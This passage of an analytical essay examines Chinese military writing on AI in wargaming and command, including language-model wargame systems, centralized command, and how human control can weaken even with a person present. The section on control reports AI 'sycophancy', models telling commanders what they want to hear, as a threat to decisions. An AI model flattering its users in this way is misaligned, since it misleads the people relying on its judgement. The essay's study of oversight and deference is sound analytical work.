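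More real data would help with some of these problems, but it is scarce. Hsieh reports that American forces were collecting more than 22 terabytes of sensor data a day, but that Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI work, complained that most of it was poorly labelled or incomplete. Chang cites the same figure as an American advantage without mentioning the complaint. Online wargames produce plenty of tidy records, but Hsieh doubts that such "clean" data can represent combat.

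Lohn (2020), in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War*, turned to chess because AI had been a critical factor there for years, but rarely in any other competition. He noted that computers had made a weaker starting position less of a handicap, and that fear of superhuman machines had sometimes led people to play strangely even against other people. While US deputy defense secretary, Robert Work had promoted teaming people with computers in war by pointing to a form of chess in which they play as a team.

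Chess is useful evidence about how competitors behave once they have strong machines. Officers who expect the enemy to have a good planning program may well choose odd plans to escape its predictions. But chess shares every feature that made Go easy for a machine to practise, so it adds nothing to the case that machines can handle war.

### What a planning aid has to beat

Someone who wants a program to help a staff, not to command an army, can accept all these objections. On a limited task, such as checking whether a convoy can reach a port in time, the program only has to do better than the staff would have done alone. It doesn't have to understand war. Human planners also use bad estimates and overlook things, and no one requires them to prove themselves in a perfect simulator before they plan.

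In a modest example from CCTV's report, officers at the PLA's Naval Aviation University had designed a manual wargame that was easy to learn, but working out the results by hand took too long. They built a version in which software does the calculations, which saves time even if the software can't work out how to win.

Planning a campaign is harder to treat as a limited task. A program that recommends a landing site has to estimate how the enemy will respond, which brings back most of the problems with simulators. To find out whether the program helps, researchers would have to give the same problem to staffs with and without it, and have judges compare the plans without knowing which staffs had used it. The contests of 2017 and 2018 put machines against people instead. Recent contests are a little closer to that test. Beijing University of Chemical Technology's *Students from the College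 of Information Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the university's team won the human-machine collaboration event at the ninth national wargaming finals, held in Suzhou in December 2025. If every team in that event had a machine partner, though, the result shows which team used its partner best but not how much the partner helped.

### Wargames with language models

The PLA now uses wargames widely enough for the question to matter in practice. CCTV reported that 2025 was the first year of large-scale wargaming trials across the armed forces. At a meeting in Xuchang, in central China, 20 units and academies demonstrated dozens of systems built on the principle of "one war, one game", which means that they follow common standards but each has detailed rules for a particular conflict. These separate rules may make the exercises more realistic, but they also make them less like Go,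 because a program that has mastered one set of rules may have to learn again for the next. Wu Keyu, of the National University of Defense Technology, told CCTV that AI had become a necessary part of wargames but that planning could not leave people out.

The technical standard that CICC issued in November 2025 gives a clearer idea of the software. The Institute of Automation proposed it, and two researchers who co-wrote the Yin review helped draft it, along with staff from the National University of Defense Technology's test and training base. Its stated uses are defence education, emergency drills and business games, so it is evidence of how Chinese engineers build wargames, not of what PLA headquarters use.

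Part of the design resembles AlphaGo's. The game gives each program its side's view of the battle, each program returns a list of actions, and the game calculates the results and repeats the cycle until one side wins. It can run without graphics or a network connection, so programs can train at high speed.

The newer part connects the game to large language models, which learn mainly from huge amounts of text and can answer questions or follow instructions in ordinary language. The game sends the model a text description and a simplified picture of the situation. The model returns an order, such as to move some tanks to a ridge, and other software converts the order into a unit, an action, a target and settings such as speed.

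AlphaGo's skill came entirely from games of Go, and the results of those games also tested its estimates of winning. A language model may have been trained on a great deal of military history and doctrine, and it can discuss a plan with an officer or respond to a situation that no programmer foresaw. But it may order something that a unit can't do, and its confidence in a plan hasn't been tested against results. Engineers could have the language model suggest plans and the simulator play them out, but the simulator's mistakes would then matter as much as before.

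Language models give little support to the argument from speed because they reply slowly. The standard has to let the system call on a model without waiting for its answer.

Chang reports that the Chinese company DataExa launched a military language model in 2023 for more than 70 uses, including command and the simulation of opponents, and that PLA systems now widely use models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He relies on a trade article and a news report, and gives no results comparing staffs with and without such an assistant.

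## What would the argument mean for human control in war?

If a machine plans better or faster than a general, an army has a reason to let the machine decide. In 2017 Kania suggested that the PLA "could prove less adverse" than the US military to taking humans out of the loop if that brought an advantage. PLA writers discussed the possibility openly, and she had found little sign that they shared the legal and ethical worries that made American officers cautious. The PLA also treats war as a science to be studied through simulation, which might make its leaders more willing to trust a calculated answer.

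In the same study, however, Kania doubted that the PLA had any consensus on the question. She also thought the PLA was unlikely to move towards "full" autonomy soon, because its leaders like to centralize control and its thinkers see advantages in combining human and machine intelligence.

Her comparison was uneven because it set the views of individual Chinese writers against the US military's official position. American officials speculated too. Takagi (2025) points out in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, said in May 2017 that AI might change the very nature of war.

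In her later work, Kania still expected China to differ from the United States but said so more mildly. Her 2019 article on wargaming concentrated on training and contests. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), she found that weapons advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" had so far built on existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was difficult to judge. In 2021 she still expected the PLA's culture and organization to lead it away from the American approach, but she cautioned that Chen Hanghui's article on the battlefield singularity was not an official view and noted that some Chinese military writers were more sceptical.

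In *Command Confrontation* (June 2025), Kania described the PLA's approach as "relatively pragmatic": it sought whatever would help in battle and did not treat traditional forms of human control as an absolute requirement, though its leaders tended to recognize the importance of people. An army with that attitude can still keep humans in control for practical reasons. Ethical discussion, which Kania had found lacking in 2017, had also grown. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) described a PLA wrestling with the benefits and challenges of AI.

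### Centralized command and delegation

PLA commanders tend to keep decisions at the top. In 2017 Kania described how information technology had made this worse through "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), in which a senior officer bypasses the chain of command to direct a distant unit or even a single weapon. A program that reads every unit's reports and drafts orders would make skip-echelon command much easier. It would also appeal to leaders who distrust their subordinates or who, like Li Qiaoming, want command to be more "scientific".

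The same habit could make them refuse to delegate to a machine. The Central Military Commission keeps direct control of missiles and of space and cyber forces, and may not want to share it with software. The PLA is also the army of the Communist Party, so a program that seemed to challenge the Party's authority would be unwelcome. Kania gives a civilian example from 2017, when the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party as "corrupt and incompetent".

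These predictions are compatible, because AI can shift control from one person to another. If a general in Beijing uses software to command a battalion directly, a human is still in the loop, but the battalion commander has lost control. PLA leaders could adopt AI widely in this way without giving up any of their own authority.

Two American analyses come close to this view. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) wrote that intelligentization "clearly seeks" a highly centralized decision process, which an enemy could attack. Both had worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. "Clearly" is too strong, since they also called the Chinese writings "not authoritative" and noted that the PLA had not adopted a definition of intelligentization.

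Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reached a similar conclusion from the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University. In his reading, the book acknowledges a need for flexibility but presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not to delegate them. A university textbook carries more weight than a newspaper essay, but Mayer quotes no passage on this point, and the 2022 work he cites for it is missing from his reference list.

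Centralized command also depends on communications, which an enemy will try to cut. A unit that loses contact with headquarters must wait or act alone, and leaders have to decide beforehand whether an officer or a program will take over. Leaders who don't trust their officers to improvise may therefore end up giving more freedom to machines at the front. Western forces have long trained junior officers to act on a commander's intent without detailed orders, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* presents this tradition as a possible advantage in using AI.

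The PLA has been trying to train such officers as well. Since 2015 its leaders have complained of the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. According to Kania, the PLA responded with harder exercises against a specialized Blue Force and encouraged frontline commanders to use their initiative. Distrust of officers has also led to the PLA's interest in machines.

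Recent purges have made the question more pressing. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi Jinping and an officer who had made his career in discipline inspection. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) argues that Xi may be betting on AI to make up for commanders he has removed or does not trust. Lim is inferring Xi's motives, and acknowledges that the reasons for the two generals' removal are uncertain.

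Lim's argument about data is stronger. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and those exaggerations would end up in the data used by a program that advises headquarters. Programs that work mainly from sensors, such as those that pick out targets in images, would be affected much less. The risk is therefore greatest in the software that would help a distrustful leader do without experienced generals.

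### What PLA writers expect machines to decide

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023 and found that 132 referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Of these 132, 40 discussed decision-making (about one in nine of all the theory articles), compared with 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing how people think and ten on understanding the battlefield. The counts show what interested the newspaper's writers, but not how many of them wanted machines to decide.

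One of the bolder forecasts had three phases. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar battles in history. Next, the model would turn the commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, firing plans and whole operational plans. Finally, AI would take part in everything from planning to combat and would dominate decisions. The supporting argument was that AI had outscored 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam, so it might well surpass most commanders. But exam questions have known answers, and exam candidates, unlike commanders, don't face an enemy.

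A new form of the Go comparison was also used to argue that AI might predict future wars without learning from past ones, because AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, had surpassed AlphaGo without learning from human games. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game it played, which nobody has for a future war.

PLA Daily printed many objections in the same year. Writers pointed out that intercepted messages and reconnaissance reports do not come with the labels that machine learning often needs, and that an enemy mixes false data with true. Some insisted that people would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Takagi concluded that the PLA knows the dangers well but hopes to design a new kind of war in which old problems no longer matter. He did not count the articles on each side.

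An earlier Japanese study gives a clearer picture of how writers would divide the work. Iida (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, surveyed Chinese military writing on AI, much of it from PLA Daily in 2018 to 2020. The mainstream view was that humans and machines would make decisions together. The most detailed scheme came from Yuan Yi, who in 2017 had asked whether AI would command future wars. In April 2019 he and two co-authors answered level by level:

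| Level | Examples | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Choosing targets, permission to fire | Mainly AI, with humans directing politically sensitive or complex actions |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning missions and resources | Humans, with some authority passing to AI |
| Strategic | Starting and ending a war, senior appointments, weapons of mass destruction | Humans, with AI only assisting |

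Yuan and his co-authors argued that air, missile and network defence should go to machines because people react too slowly. AlphaGo's victory is more relevant to campaign planning, where they would give machines only part of the decision.

Iida found no consensus among Chinese writers, who did not even share a term for joint decisions. Li Minghai, of the National Defense University, expected advances in neural networks to eventually allow decisions without people. Others wanted humans to keep the final say at higher levels, however good the technology became. Iida and Takagi both relied heavily on PLA Daily, so their agreement partly reflects what one official newspaper was willing to print.

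Lim searched far more of that newspaper, over 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of the increase came from growing coverage of AI, since articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. As a share of those articles, the assurances rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Lim's keyword count cannot distinguish a considered argument from a stock phrase, but it does show that the PLA's official newspaper has kept repeating the assurance as its coverage of AI has grown.

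### How control can weaken with a human present

A commander can have the final decision and still have little control over it. The most familiar cause is deference. Officers who find that a program is right 19 times in 20 soon learn that checking it rarely turns up a mistake, and they may stop checking before it makes one. A more reliable program makes this worse, because its users get less practice at finding mistakes. If they approve everything, the outcome is the same as if the program had decided alone.

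Lack of time has a similar effect. Suppose a program proposes 60 strikes an hour and an officer needs three minutes to check each one, so the officer can check only 20. If the unit wants to keep up with the program, the officer has to approve the other 40 without checking them, though the record will show that a human approved all 60. More officers would help, but they would also slow the process that the army bought the program to speed up.

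PLA writers admired AlphaGo because it found moves that no expert expected. If a program produces a military plan of that kind and nobody can explain it, the commander cannot judge it by asking whether an experienced officer would have chosen it, because its value lies in being a plan that no officer would choose. A commander who rejects every strange plan gains little from the machine, but one who accepts them all will accept some mistakes. The program's own confidence estimate may not help either. In the game it lost to Lee Sedol, AlphaGo still estimated that it was ahead for several moves after the one that turned the game, so a general watching that estimate would have seen no reason to intervene.

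A program can also mislead commanders by agreeing with them. The South China Morning Post reported on a PLA Daily article warning that AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear even when the user is plainly wrong, threatens the quality of command decisions. A general who already favours an attack may take the program's agreement for a second opinion. If junior officers hesitate to contradict their seniors, nobody else may question the plan.

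Operators in other militaries also defer to machines and act in haste. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet after their system classified it as an incoming missile. Both airmen died. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and no good way to check the classification.

### Practice and official positions

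The nearest thing to a Chinese AI general is a "virtual commander" built by researchers at the National Defense University's joint operations college in Shijiazhuang, according to Stephen Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (June 2024). It held supreme command in large computer wargames involving all branches of the PLA but was "strictly confined" to the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, humans kept command at headquarters, under the principle that the Party commands the gun. The researchers had modelled the program on human commanders, including their personalities and flaws, so it was not meant to surpass them as AlphaGo surpassed Go players.

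The report warrants some caution. It relied on a paper by Jia Chenxing's team in a Chinese journal on command and simulation. Five months earlier, the South China Morning Post had used a paper from what appears to be the same journal to connect the PLA with commercial language models, and shares in the technology company Baidu fell 11.5 percent. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* called that story a complete misrepresentation of a badly written paper that showed no link with the PLA. News coverage can easily present a laboratory paper as a military programme, though this dispute does not show that the later report was wrong.

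Procurement records give firmer evidence of what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, including some for AI decision-support systems. A request shows that someone in the PLA wanted such a system, but not that a company delivered it or that a commander follows its advice.

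Chinese officials say publicly that AI should not replace human decision-makers on the battlefield, but PLA Daily has described more than one way to divide the work. In January 2025, The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* reported that the newspaper preferred a model in which humans plan and AI executes. Under that model, people may not approve each action. The report also said that machines would analyse data and suggest actions and commanders would make the final decisions, in which case people would approve actions that a machine may have devised.

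The clearest official commitment came in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement matches the strategic level of Yuan Yi's scheme, but it does not cover conventional campaigns or the software that might warn leaders of an attack.

China also says it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when conditions are ripe", though in December 2025 it abstained on a UN resolution about them. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks lists five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, work without human control throughout a task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, one with an off switch would not count, however little its operators supervise it.

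American policy also does not require a person to approve every shot. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American air and missile defences were already highly automated when Kania wrote in 2017, so Yuan's proposal to let machines run air defence is closer to American practice than one would expect from American speeches.

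### A small set of translated texts

Foreign readers have based their view of Chinese thinking on a small part of it. They know most of the early articles through Kania's 2017 study, and later analysts built on her work. Iida credits her as a pioneer, and Mayer cites her on China's readiness to use AI with fewer restrictions. If she overestimated how much support a writer had inside the PLA, other authors could repeat the mistake without reading the Chinese text.

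In 2019 The Economist reported the conclusion of the 2016 workshop on AlphaGo and command in the words of a single source, and an American Go journal then quoted The Economist.

Much more material is available. According to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a single PLA Daily column on intelligentized warfare had run more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Iida and Takagi reduced their dependence on Kania by consulting Chinese articles themselves, and Lim did so by searching the full text of PLA Daily.
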